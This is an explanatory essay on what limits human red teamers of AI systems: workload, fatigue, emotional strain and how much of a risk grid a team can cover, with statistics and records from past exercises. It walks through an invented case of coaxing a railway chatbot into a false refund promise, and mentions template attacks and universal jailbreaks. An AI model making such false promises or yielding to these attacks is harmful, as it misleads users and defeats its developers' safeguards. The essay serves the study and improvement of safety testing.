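# Human capacity limits in red teaming and manual adversarial testing of AI systems

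## What human red teamers do and what limits them

Red teaming means probing an AI system to make it fail, so that its developers can find and fix the failures. Red teamers, also called testers, mostly work through an ordinary chat window. They type a prompt, read the response and try again until the system gives an answer its developers never wanted it to give or time runs out.

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and says red referred to the Soviet Union. A red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in its own side's plans. In the 1980s the US National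 Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems, and the practice spread through cybersecurity. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming lost part of its original purpose when it was applied to AI. Traditional red teaming questioned the assumptions behind a whole plan, ideally before anyone carried it out, whereas AI red teaming mostly looks for flaws in a finished model. The complaint is fair, but most testers now do the narrower job.

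Human red teamers vary widely, so a finding about one group may not hold for another. Some work for the company that built the system, while others work for security firms or volunteer. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic recruited several hundred crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming works, 38 of which used human testers. Testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of a security professional's work.

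Red teaming differs from running a benchmark, which gives every system the same tasks and scores the answers in the same way. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the main advantage of red teams as their ability to adapt to the system they are testing. A tester who notices an odd answer can investigate it further, which a fixed set of questions does not allow. However, red team results are hard to compare, and a failure to find problems is only weak evidence that a system is safe. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) writes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning, especially for teams with limited access or resources. Human limits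 add to this problem because an exhausted team can miss weaknesses and produce the same clean report it would for a safe system.

Software can now write and send attacks too, and on standard benchmarks it finds more failures than people do, for less money. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts this but argues that the comparison covers only harms somebody has already listed, and that an automated attacker searches the list more thoroughly without noticing what it omits. In a small test, 75 harmful requests in English drew no unsafe answers from a Llama model, while the same requests in five other languages drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Software did the translating and judging, and no human tester took part, so the result shows a gap in English-language testing but not that people would have found it. Whether automated attackers can find such harms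 unaided is an open empirical question, and Gaikwad acknowledges that the answer could refute the argument. For now people still decide what to look for, and even a fully automated run starts from instructions that a person drafted, as Feffer and colleagues point out.

### One attempt, from instruction to report

An attempt is one try at producing a failure, usually one conversation with the system. Here is an invented one. A railway wants to put a chat assistant on its website and worries that the assistant will promise refunds the railway does not owe. (Air Canada had to answer in 2024 for a false claim by its support chatbot.) A tester, call her Ruth, receives this instruction:

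> Get the assistant to promise a refund that the railway's rules do not allow. Write as a first-time traveller who has missed a connection, and do not ask for a refund outright. Send at least four messages on one topic, each under 30 words. Mark each reply as acceptable or not, ignoring spelling and grammar mistakes.

Meta's testers in 2021 had to draw offensive language out of a chatbot without using clearly offensive words themselves. They also had to keep their messages to 30 words and mark every reply, ignoring spelling, grammatical and factual errors. Anthropic told its crowdworkers not to raise several topics in one conversation. Researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, asked testers to hold conversations of several turns and judge how harmful the answers were.

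Ruth first has to read her instruction, which contains eight requirements. To make sense of them, she also needs to know that the railway refunds a ticket only if its train runs more than an hour late. All this is easy enough to understand but harder to keep in mind while she does something else.

Next Ruth chooses an approach, which the instruction doesn't specify. She could plead, claim that a clerk at the station has already agreed, or ask for help with the claim form and hope that the assistant makes a promise along the way. She decides on the claim form. Gillespie and colleagues describe the tester's job as taking on a persona, inventing the plan that such a person would follow, and evaluating the output. To invent the plan, the tester draws on whatever she knows about people, railways and which tactics work on chat assistants. Some organisers help with this step (KAIST supplied cards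 with strategy hints), and others rely on the tester's own ideas.

She then writes that her train arrived twelve minutes late and she missed the last connection. The assistant apologises and suggests a night bus. She asks how people usually fill in the claim form, and it explains, adding that the railway decides each claim separately. The assistant hasn't promised anything yet, so she has to change her plan mid-conversation. Her third message must still sound like a stranded traveller, steer the conversation towards money without asking for it, and stay under 30 words. She also still has to mark the reply she has just read. She writes that she is counting on the claim to pay for a hotel, and the assistant replies that she will have her money within ten days. She asks whether she can safely book the room, and it says yes.

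Ruth now judges the result. Twelve minutes is well short of an hour, and "will have" reads as a promise, so this is a failure. If the assistant had written "should have", two careful people might disagree. Ruth also has to drop the part she has been playing and apply a rule fairly to an outcome she was trying to bring about. Some exercises reward performance, so she may have a bonus depending on her judgment. Other exercises give this step to an annotator, who only judges whether an attempt produced a failure.

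Before she gets the next instruction, Ruth writes up which reply broke which rule, what led up to it, and how serious the failure is. Some organisers accept free text and others require a template, but either way she has to work out why the third message worked when the second did not, because the railway's engineers will struggle to fix a failure they cannot reproduce.

### Four limits that need different remedies

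Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. For Ruth it probably peaks at the third message. She may forget a mark or exceed the word limit, which would be visible in the record. It would be worse if she followed every rule she can count but had no attention left for a clever approach, because nobody reading the record would notice. The organiser can redesign the task to reduce the load by cutting requirements, showing the refund rule beside the chat, letting software count the words, or giving the marking to an annotator afterwards. A break doesn't help, because Ruth returns to the same eight requirements and still needs most of them at once.

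Fatigue is a decline in performance or effort that comes with time spent on a task, even if the instruction stays the same. By her thirtieth conversation, Ruth may be reusing the twelve-minute delay and stopping at the fourth message because four is the minimum. A break, a shorter session or a second tester may well help. A simpler instruction might delay the decline, but she would still have thirty conversations to complete.

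To distinguish load from fatigue, an organiser can look at when mistakes occur. Mistakes on the first attempt point to load or missing skill, while mistakes that become more frequent over a shift point to fatigue. An average over the whole shift hides this timing. Testers also improve with practice, so an early gain in skill can mask an early loss of energy.

The railway example leaves out emotional strain because its material is harmless. Other testers have to write as a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, and then read what the system offers such a person. One tester quoted by Gillespie and colleagues suggested a motto for the work: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Being good at the job therefore means more exposure to disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this work "interactional labor", in which the tester takes part in the conversation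 rather than only reviewing its output. A single conversation might distress even a tester who is rested and has clear instructions. Organisers can warn people in advance, let them refuse or choose topics, and make room for support among colleagues. They also encourage breaks, but rest between sessions is unlikely to be enough by itself, because content moderators, who do comparable work for social media platforms, have reported symptoms long after the work ended.

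Coverage is a limit on the team more than on any one person. It means how much of a system's risk surface the team has tried, and how evenly. The risk surface is every combination of harm, user, topic and situation in which the system might fail, and it can be divided into a grid with one cell for each combination. If the railway lists six harms, five kinds of traveller and eight situations, the grid has 240 cells, and Ruth's conversation has tested one of them, once. Even if she were perfectly fresh, calm and clear about her task, she would still test one cell at a time, and ten colleagues with a free choice might all think of the missed connection. More testers would help, as would a better way of spreading them across the grid. Organisers can generate instructions from the grid (parameterised instructions), or leave part of it to automated red teaming.

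Researchers assert these limits more often than they measure them. CSET calls testers' time and capacity inherently constrained. Feffer and colleagues write that people face practical limits on sustained engagement, and that limited time and resources restrict how much of the risk surface an exercise covers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that manual testing is slow and can be inconsistent. These claims are plausible, but none rests on measurements of load or fatigue in testers. The time limits of past exercises are not clear evidence either, since a 30-minute cap may have been set to protect testers' concentration or only to stay within budget. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on strain in red teamers and drew on the much larger literature about content moderators.

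Bengio and colleagues state that the choice of testers and the wording of their instructions also "can significantly influence the outcomes, including the risk surface covered", as can the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Their evidence on testers and instructions is limited, since they cite only STAR, a 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers. The claim is still plausible because, according to CSET, organisers pick testers and scenarios according to the harms they expect, so the harms they fail to expect become blind spots.

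Newer evidence on instructions comes from tests with AI attackers, not people. Feffer and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions from five human exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to an AI attacker, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attack success rate (the share of attempts judged to have produced a failure) was 21.7% for instructions with worked examples and 14.4% for those without, though the examples came with particular templates, and something else in those templates may explain the gap. The rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. These figures are not evidence of cognitive load, because a language model does not have a person's working memory, and if load were the cause, the longest instructions should have done worst. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies with people.

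The remedies for the four limits also conflict with each other. If testers may refuse upsetting topics, the cells with the most upsetting harms will tend to get the fewest attempts. Having annotators do the marking gives the tester less to do but exposes a second person to the same material. An organiser who wants even coverage has to tell testers which cell to try, which makes the instructions longer. Ruth had so much to keep in mind partly because her instructions specified the traveller and the situation.

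## How much of the risk surface a team can cover

The railway's grid has only 240 cells because its assistant has one job, but a general-purpose chatbot needs a much larger grid. Suppose its developer has 20 safety rules and wants testers to attack each one at three levels of adversariality (how hard the tester pushes), in six use cases such as looking up facts or writing a story, and with 18 target groups. That makes 20 × 3 × 6 × 18 = 6,480 cells. This grid is invented, but *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) used the same four dimensions at Google DeepMind to write instructions for human testers.

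If the developer wants 30 attempts in each cell, the team has to make 194,400. STAR's testers averaged 11.6 minutes per attempt (1,614 hours for 8,360 attempts). At that pace, the job takes about 37,600 hours, or a year's full-time work for 21 people, not counting annotators. Even with 30 attempts per cell, a measured failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

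Some of these cells make no sense, because a rule such as the one against dangerous medical advice has no obvious target group. Weidinger and colleagues specified a group only for hate speech and stereotypes. If just two of the 20 rules needed a target group, the grid would shrink to 972 cells and the work to about 5,600 hours.

The developer can also accept less detail. As Weidinger and colleagues point out, the number of attempts has to grow with the product of the parameter values only if somebody wants a reliable result for every combination. Spread evenly over the full grid, 8,360 attempts come to 418 per rule and 464 per target group, which is plenty, but only 23 for each pairing of a rule with a group and 1.3 per cell. However, averages over whole rules can hide a failure that appears in only one combination.

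### Visiting every cell

Suppose a computer picks the cell for each attempt uniformly at random. With n cells, one attempt misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/n, and N attempts all miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^N, which is close to exp(−N/n) when n is large. The expected share of cells tested is therefore about 1 − exp(−N/n). For 8,360 attempts on 6,480 cells, this is 72%, which leaves about 1,780 cells untested even though there are more attempts than cells.

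If each attempt lands in a random cell of a grid with n cells, and k cells are still empty, the chance of filling a new one is k/n, so the team needs n/k attempts on average to fill the next. Adding these averages gives n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) attempts to fill the whole grid, which is the solution to the coupon collector problem. For this grid of 6,480 cells, the total is about 60,600 attempts. The last cell alone takes 6,480 of them on average, and the last ten take almost a third of the total.

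A team that works through a shuffled list with no repeats visits every cell in 6,480 attempts. *On a Conjecture on Uniform Group Drawings in the Coupon Collector Problem* (Berend and Sher, 2025) gives formulas that show partial planning helps too. If each tester's sheet of ten different cells is a new random draw from the whole grid, the team needs about 6,060 sheets to visit every cell. If the organiser first divides the grid into 648 sheets that do not overlap and then draws sheets at random, the team needs about 4,570.

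Testers who choose for themselves will do worse than the random draw, because they will favour some cells over others. In the coupon collector problem, where each coupon stands for a cell, the expected time to collect every coupon is shortest when all are equally likely, a result Berend and Sher credit to Boneh and Hofri. Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015), in *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem*, proved that equal chances are also best for reaching any fixed number of different coupons, even when some draws are blanks, such as attempts that fall outside the grid. *The coupon collector urn model with unequal probabilities in ecology and evolution* (2016) shows that, for a fixed number of attempts, uneven chances reduce the number of different cells a team can expect to visit.

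If testers put 80% of their attempts into the 20% of cells they find most familiar, 8,360 attempts reach 42% of the grid instead of 72%. Visiting every cell then takes about 237,000 attempts, nearly four times as many as before.

| Goal and procedure | Attempts | Hours at 11.6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell once, from a shuffled list | 6,480 | 1,250 |
| Every cell at least once, even random draws | 60,600 | 11,700 |
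| Every cell 30 times, from a list | 194,400 | 37,600 |
| Every cell at least once, 80% of draws in 20% of cells | 237,000 | 45,800 |

### What a clean cell proves

A team can visit a cell without triggering a failure it contains. If each attempt in the cell has an independent chance p of producing the failure, N attempts all come up clean with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is the p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

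Thirty clean attempts on a cell leave room for a failure rate of about 10%, so any single cell could still fail one time in ten even if the whole 37,600-hour programme found nothing. The 194,400 clean attempts across the grid bound the average failure rate at about 0.0015%, but a single cell failing one time in ten would produce that average if the other 6,479 never failed.

Tighter bounds on the failure rate quickly require more hours than a team has. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system that fails 1% of the time, and 2,995 for one that fails 0.1% of the time. Running 299 trials in each of 6,480 cells would take about 375,000 hours.

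The same arithmetic limits automated testing at a larger scale. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically contain no failure, which by the rule of three puts the rate somewhere below 0.15%. Its proposed method adjusts the model's scores for possible next words to make the failure more common, measures the raised rate, and uses it to estimate the original one. This helps when someone has already specified the failure, but a tester using a chat window can't access those scores.

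The rule of three also requires every attempt to be independent and to have the same chance of success, and human attempts rarely meet either condition. Ruth tries the claim form after pleading fails, and she bases her third conversation on what she learned in the first two. Thirty variations on the claim form may provide little more evidence than one. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each shaped by the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Milder dependence also reduces the information that a set of attempts provides. Under a standard correction that Kaur describes, 30 attempts in groups of ten related ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 16 independent attempts.

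None of this makes adaptive testing worse than a fixed list of prompts. A good tester finds things that random prompts would not, so a clean result from one can be strong evidence. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable model one time in ten. If that campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much. If the campaign also broke acceptable models 85% of the time, the factor would be only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and to measure real ones a laboratory has to try its testers on a model it already knows to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results of testing them.

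### Easy failures and hard ones

Usability researchers asked a similar question about how many people should test a new interface. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed in 1993 that k testers will find a share 1 − (1 − p)^k of an interface's problems, where p is the chance that one tester finds any given problem. If p is 0.3, five testers find 83% of the problems and ten find 97%. This formula is the basis for the popular advice that five users are enough.

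The curve uses the same p for every problem, which is a weakness when it is applied to red teaming. Suppose half of a chatbot's failures are easy, with a 55% chance that any one tester finds them, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 0.3, but five testers find only 60% of the failures. Fifteen testers find 77%, where the curve predicts more than 99%. By then they have found the easy failures but are still missing nearly half of the hard ones, which could well include the most serious. An organiser who estimates p from the failures the team has found makes the error worse, because that average leaves out the failures nobody found.

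Language models seem to fail unevenly across prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three samples each. A few pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. If every prompt had failed at its model's average rate, only about two-thirds of the pairs would have had no failures.

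The curve also treats testers as independent of each other, which they are not if they all think of the missed connection.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Ecologists can estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them, without knowing p. The same method works for kinds of failure. Suppose the railway's testers make 400 attempts and record 60 failures, which an annotator sorts into 20 kinds. Nine of these kinds appeared once and four appeared twice.

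The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure at f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of attempts. Here that is 9/400, or a little over 2%. The reasoning is that each of the nine attempts that produced these kinds would have revealed something new to a team that had already made the other 399. The railway should expect to make about 44 more attempts, which would take eight and a half hours, before it finds the next new kind.

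Chao1 estimates the number of missing kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. (A small correction for sample size makes no difference here.) Many kinds seen once and few seen twice suggest a long tail of rare ones. The railway's counts give 81/8, or about ten missing kinds on top of the 20 it knows, so it appears to have found two-thirds of them. That share is a maximum because Chao1 estimates the minimum number missing, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains for music collections.

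*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these estimators into software testing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds another program enormous numbers of random inputs. In one example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on an image-processing library. After 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths through the code, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was seven in a million, and the Chao1 estimate of the share of paths already found was 77.6%.

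Later estimates from the same run were less reliable, however. Chao1 implied a total of about 6,370 paths at 12 hours, about 5,200 at 24 hours, and 5,408 after a week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392. The 12-hour estimate was well above the final one, although Chao1 is supposed to give a minimum, and the 24-hour estimate was below the number of paths eventually found. Böhme notes that the fuzzer builds new inputs on earlier successes, which breaks the assumption of independent draws and may explain the swings. Human testers also build on earlier successes. If a tester finds a trick and uses it five times, it no longer counts as a kind seen only once, so the estimated risk falls even though nobody has looked anywhere new.

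The estimates also depend on who is testing. In the example of testers who put 80% of their attempts into a fifth of the grid, Good-Turing gives a 15% chance that the next attempt will land in a new cell. That is correct for those testers, but 58% of the cells are still untested, and customers may well reach them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue for this reason that f₁/N describes the risk to users only if users supplied the reports. They add that each encounter has to be counted separately. Many organisers keep only one entry per failure, which makes every kind appear once and the formula useless. Their "upper bound" holds on average but can fail in a single sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true value almost half the time.

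Researchers have recently started to use these methods on language models, mainly to estimate how much a model might still say that it hasn't said yet. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings a model's answers to a question contain. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has but has not yet expressed, and *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) estimates how many new brands and websites further calls would turn up. Repeated calls to a model are closer to independent draws than a group of testers' findings are, but small samples can still cause errors. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), five more answers should add about one new meaning, but Chao1 gives a higher number because it estimates all the meanings not yet seen,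 including those that would take more than five answers to appear.

A related method, capture-recapture, would suit red teams better because it compares what different testers find. Suppose one tester finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second tester has found half of the first one's failures. If the second tester has also found half of all failures, the estimated total is 20. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of what AI agents did, and cites a system that uses the method to judge how complete a security audit by language models is. The weakness is again dependence, because two testers with the same habits find too many of the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. None of these studies uses failures found by human red teamers, so the estimates may not hold for human red teaming.

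### Harms outside the grid

The main objection to this arithmetic is that somebody chose how to divide the grid into cells. If the developer merges the 20 rules into five broader ones, the grid shrinks to 1,620 cells, and the same 8,360 attempts cover 99% of it instead of 72%, even though the team has done no more testing. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader can see the grid and judge whether its divisions are sensible.

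A harm that has no cell in the grid is a more serious problem. A team could test all 6,480 cells 300 times and never find it, and no estimate made from those attempts would reveal it. Kaur states formally that a clean result on one set of inputs does not limit how high the failure rate could be in real use unless something links those inputs to real use. Gaikwad's point about automated attackers and unlisted harms applies equally to people working through a grid.

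STAR offers some evidence that this happens. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of its dialogues by theme, along with conversations that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. Of the 3,165 flagged conversations, 426 concerned image analysis or software, while none of the 3,976 STAR dialogues did. Another 954 concerned advice and recommendations, compared with 52 in STAR. Part of the gap is deliberate, since STAR tested a particular set of rules and users may flag an answer just for being useless. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that the task design contributed, because testers could not upload files as real users can.

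Letting testers choose freely would not have closed this gap. The same comparison included two exercises with more open instructions, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON. The image and software theme accounted for one of 3,767 dialogues in the first and 11 of 3,883 in the second. Testers who choose freely also work from a list of harms, but it is in their heads, so nobody can check it for omissions. I still prefer the written list, with some attempts set aside for testers to try whatever they like and a new row added whenever they find a failure that fits no cell.

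Setting aside a fifth of the 8,360 attempts would modestly reduce the share of the grid that random draws visit, from 72% to 64%.

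## What records of red-teaming exercises show

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which 324 crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's language models between November 2021 and June 2022. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. The paper's detailed description and the released dataset of 38,961 attempts make this the best-documented early record of how people red team when they can make as many attempts as they like.

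Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each task consisted of five conversations. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task and could then choose to do more tasks. They could finish at least two tasks an hour, so an attempt took six minutes or less, about half as long as in STAR.

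The 50 busiest workers averaged about 620 attempts each, which at that pace took up to 62 hours. The other 274 averaged 28 attempts, or less than three hours. Any average over all the attempts, such as a success rate, therefore mostly reflects the work of those 50 people. They also had the most opportunity to tire, but the published figures do not show how long their sessions were.

### Skill, repetition and missing topics

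Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's skill at attacking AI models, adjusting for the type of model and how harmful the worker's plan was. Some workers were far better or far worse than average. The estimate used an automated harmfulness score instead of the workers' own ratings, so workers who rated themselves generously gained no advantage. However, the scoring model was trained on workers' choices between pairs of replies, and the busiest workers probably made most of those choices.

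Some workers saved effort by reusing a template. They asked for an insulting term that began with a given letter and applied to a given target, then changed the letter or the target and asked again. Each change counted as a new attempt and took almost no thought. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to paying by the task, since workers could earn more by finishing faster. Professionals who protect users of online platforms had advised the researchers to pay for time instead of quotas. The researchers did this for a separate reviewing task but still paid most of the attackers by the task.

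The nearly 39,000 attempts also missed entire kinds of failure. No worker tried to obtain harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. In informal testing, Anthropic's staff found other successful types of attack that do not appear in the released data. The instructions gave a few example topics and otherwise let workers choose, in the hope of encouraging creativity. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have mentioned code, and they are unsure how much direction is best. More attempts by the same workers would probably not have filled the gap, since the busiest had each made hundreds without trying to obtain harmful code.

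People also disagreed about which attempts had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale the attackers had used. Agreement among the four ratings was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The attackers reported success in about 35% of attempts, but different judges could easily have produced a different figure.

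The same exercise surveyed the well-being of reviewers, who read other people's conversations and could skip any that looked upsetting. It did not survey the attackers. Fifteen reviewers sent 49 responses, rating feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". The researchers had hoped to track changes over time by sending the survey after every 100 conversations, but they sent it by hand and replies came irregularly. They published only averages over all the responses, which can't show whether reviewers' moods declined during the exercise.

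### Two larger exercises

Public exercises have since attracted many more people. At DEF CON 31 in August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight companies' models, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, presented in random order. They held 17,469 conversations, or about eight each. If everyone used one full session, they spent 1,870 hours in total. Anthropic's crowdworkers may have spent twice as many hours in total, with a seventh as many people. The release includes little about how results varied between participants beyond the top three scores of 510, 440 and 360 points.

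*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 30-day red-teaming competition that targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a calendar or a customer database. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each. The published results do not include the hours they worked, so it is unclear whether 900 attempts took a weekend or a month.

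Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the competition, published the ten best results, which range from 835 to 924 unique successes. Those ten people, about 0.5% of the participants, account for at least 14% of all successes. The top five tied at 924, which is 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models. At least one of the 22 models joined late, so these five had probably broken every combination that counted. If so, the number of targets limited their scores, and the scores don't show how much more they had the energy or ideas to do.

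The 924 successes came from fewer than 924 distinct ideas, because many attacks worked on several models and in several scenarios with only small changes. One attack, which had a blank for the harmful request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one model. It resembles the crowdworkers' template, but here the repetition was useful because it exposed a weakness that many systems shared. When a tester repeats an attack, organisers should therefore check whether each repetition reveals anything before attributing it to laziness or fatigue.

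| | Anthropic, 2021–22 | DEF CON 31, 2023 | Agent competition, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 324 | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 |
| Time per person | No fixed limit | 50 minutes | Any amount within 30 days |
| Attempts | 38,961 | 17,469 | About 1.8 million |
| Average per tester | 120 | 8 | 900 |
| Spread | About 15% of testers made 80% of attempts | Only the top three scores | Top ten had at least 14% of successes |
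| Reward | Mostly by the task | Prizes for the top three | $171,800 in prizes |

These averages reflect the rules as much as human capacity. The DEF CON session was near the short end of the range for past exercises. The 2025 competition encouraged many quick attempts by offering prizes for the number and speed of successes. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 testers made more than 272,000 attacks in a later competition, or about 590 each.

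### How long one finding takes

Experts now need much longer to find a failure in the best-defended systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In both, experts looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a system to answer a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system because they could exploit a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

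The increase is very uneven. The institute found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic attacks, and that a system with strong protection against biological misuse could be much weaker in other areas. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Robustness varied in the 2025 agent competition too, where the most robust model failed about once in 68 attempts and the least robust about once in 15.

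Short exercises are much less informative where defences have improved. A 50-minute session would have been long enough for an expert to break the first system but not the second. Thirty attempts at STAR's pace take 5.8 hours, which is also less time than the experts needed to break the second system. Thirty attempts may still be enough to find smaller failures, since a single bad answer is easier to find than a universal jailbreak. But a team looking for the most serious failures could easily stop too early and report that it found nothing.

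Fatigue also matters more in longer searches. A tester can finish a ten-minute search before tiring, but a seven-hour one fills a working day. Splitting the day among seven people might keep them fresh, though each would have to learn how the system responds, and perhaps none would get far enough to develop the new attack. The institute's figures measure how much effort the experts needed, but not how they divided it or how their performance changed over time.

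### More people or more hours

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for each security flaw they report, offer better evidence on whether to add people or hours. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies.

A study of bug bounty programmes found that a researcher's chance of earning another reward in the same programme fell quickly. On the study's fitted curve, the chance of reaching a kth reward is proportional to k^−1.85. For every 100 researchers who earn a first reward, about 28 earn a second and only one or two earn a tenth. The decline is slower when rewards are counted across all programmes, with about 48 researchers earning a second and nine earning a tenth. Researchers who had found few further bugs in one company's software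 often went on to find bugs in another's.

Meanwhile, the number of bugs found grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain both results by differences between people. Each researcher finds the bugs that their particular skills and habits of thought make visible, and then has trouble finding more. They recommend that companies recruit new people instead of working harder to keep the ones who have already done well.

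That is a good argument for adding people, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Nobody varied the number of researchers while keeping everything else the same, and a large, popular product may attract more researchers and also contain more bugs. Programmes also commonly pay only the first person to report a bug, so the rewards leave out the time that others spent finding it again. This wasted work probably increases as more people search.

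The fall in rewards per person may not show exhausted ability either, because many researchers seem to leave for newer programmes where the easy bugs are still available. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. Maillart and colleagues could not observe how long anyone searched, so they could not distinguish people who had run out of ideas from people who had found better-paid work.

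A handful of people succeeded hundreds of times in the agent competition, which seems to contradict the bounty results, probably because the two counted success differently. A bounty usually requires a bug nobody has reported, while competitors earned credit for using an old attack on a new model. A few skilled people with plenty of time may therefore be enough to find out which systems share a known weakness. For finding unknown weaknesses, recruiting people who think differently from those already on the team makes more sense.

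### Why these records cannot measure fatigue

Testers choose when to stop, so those who tire disappear from the data. Suppose the railway hires 20 testers who each have a 30% success rate for their first 20 attempts. Ten of them then tire, and their rate drops to 10% for five attempts before they go home. The team's average falls to 20% for those five attempts, then returns to 30%. A chart of the average would show only a brief dip, even though half the testers tired badly. If those ten had gone home as soon as they felt tired, the chart would show no dip.

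The average success rate can rise when nobody improves, because weak testers may give up early after repeated failures and leave the strong ones to make the later attempts. The 50 workers who made most of Anthropic's attempts may have been people who tired slowly, found the work easy or needed the money, so their stamina is a poor guide to how long a typical tester can work.

Paying testers by the task rewards behaviour that looks like fatigue. A fresh tester who wants to earn more per hour has reason to cut the same corners as Ruth in her thirtieth conversation. Survey researchers use the term satisficing for giving answers that are just good enough to move on. Timing might distinguish the two causes, since repetition from fatigue should increase during a session and ease after a rest, whereas a template used to earn more per hour can appear in the first task and return the next morning.

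To look for such patterns, researchers can compare each tester's later attempts with the same person's earlier ones. A simple version would estimate

log-odds of success = a + b × (attempts so far this session) + c × (attempts in earlier sessions)

with adjustments for the AI model and the topic. The log-odds are a way of expressing a probability that suits this kind of calculation. Each tester has a separate value of a, which represents skill. A negative b means that success declines during a session, as fatigue would predict, and a positive c means that testers improve with experience. The two effects can be separated because a night's rest resets the first count but not the second.

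The analysis by Ganguli and colleagues includes a separate skill level for each worker but no term for time. Their released data identify the worker, the AI model and the result of each attempt, but the accompanying description lists no fields for time or order. Adding both would make the dataset much more useful for studying fatigue. Maillart and colleagues follow people from one success to the next, but they count rewards instead of hours.

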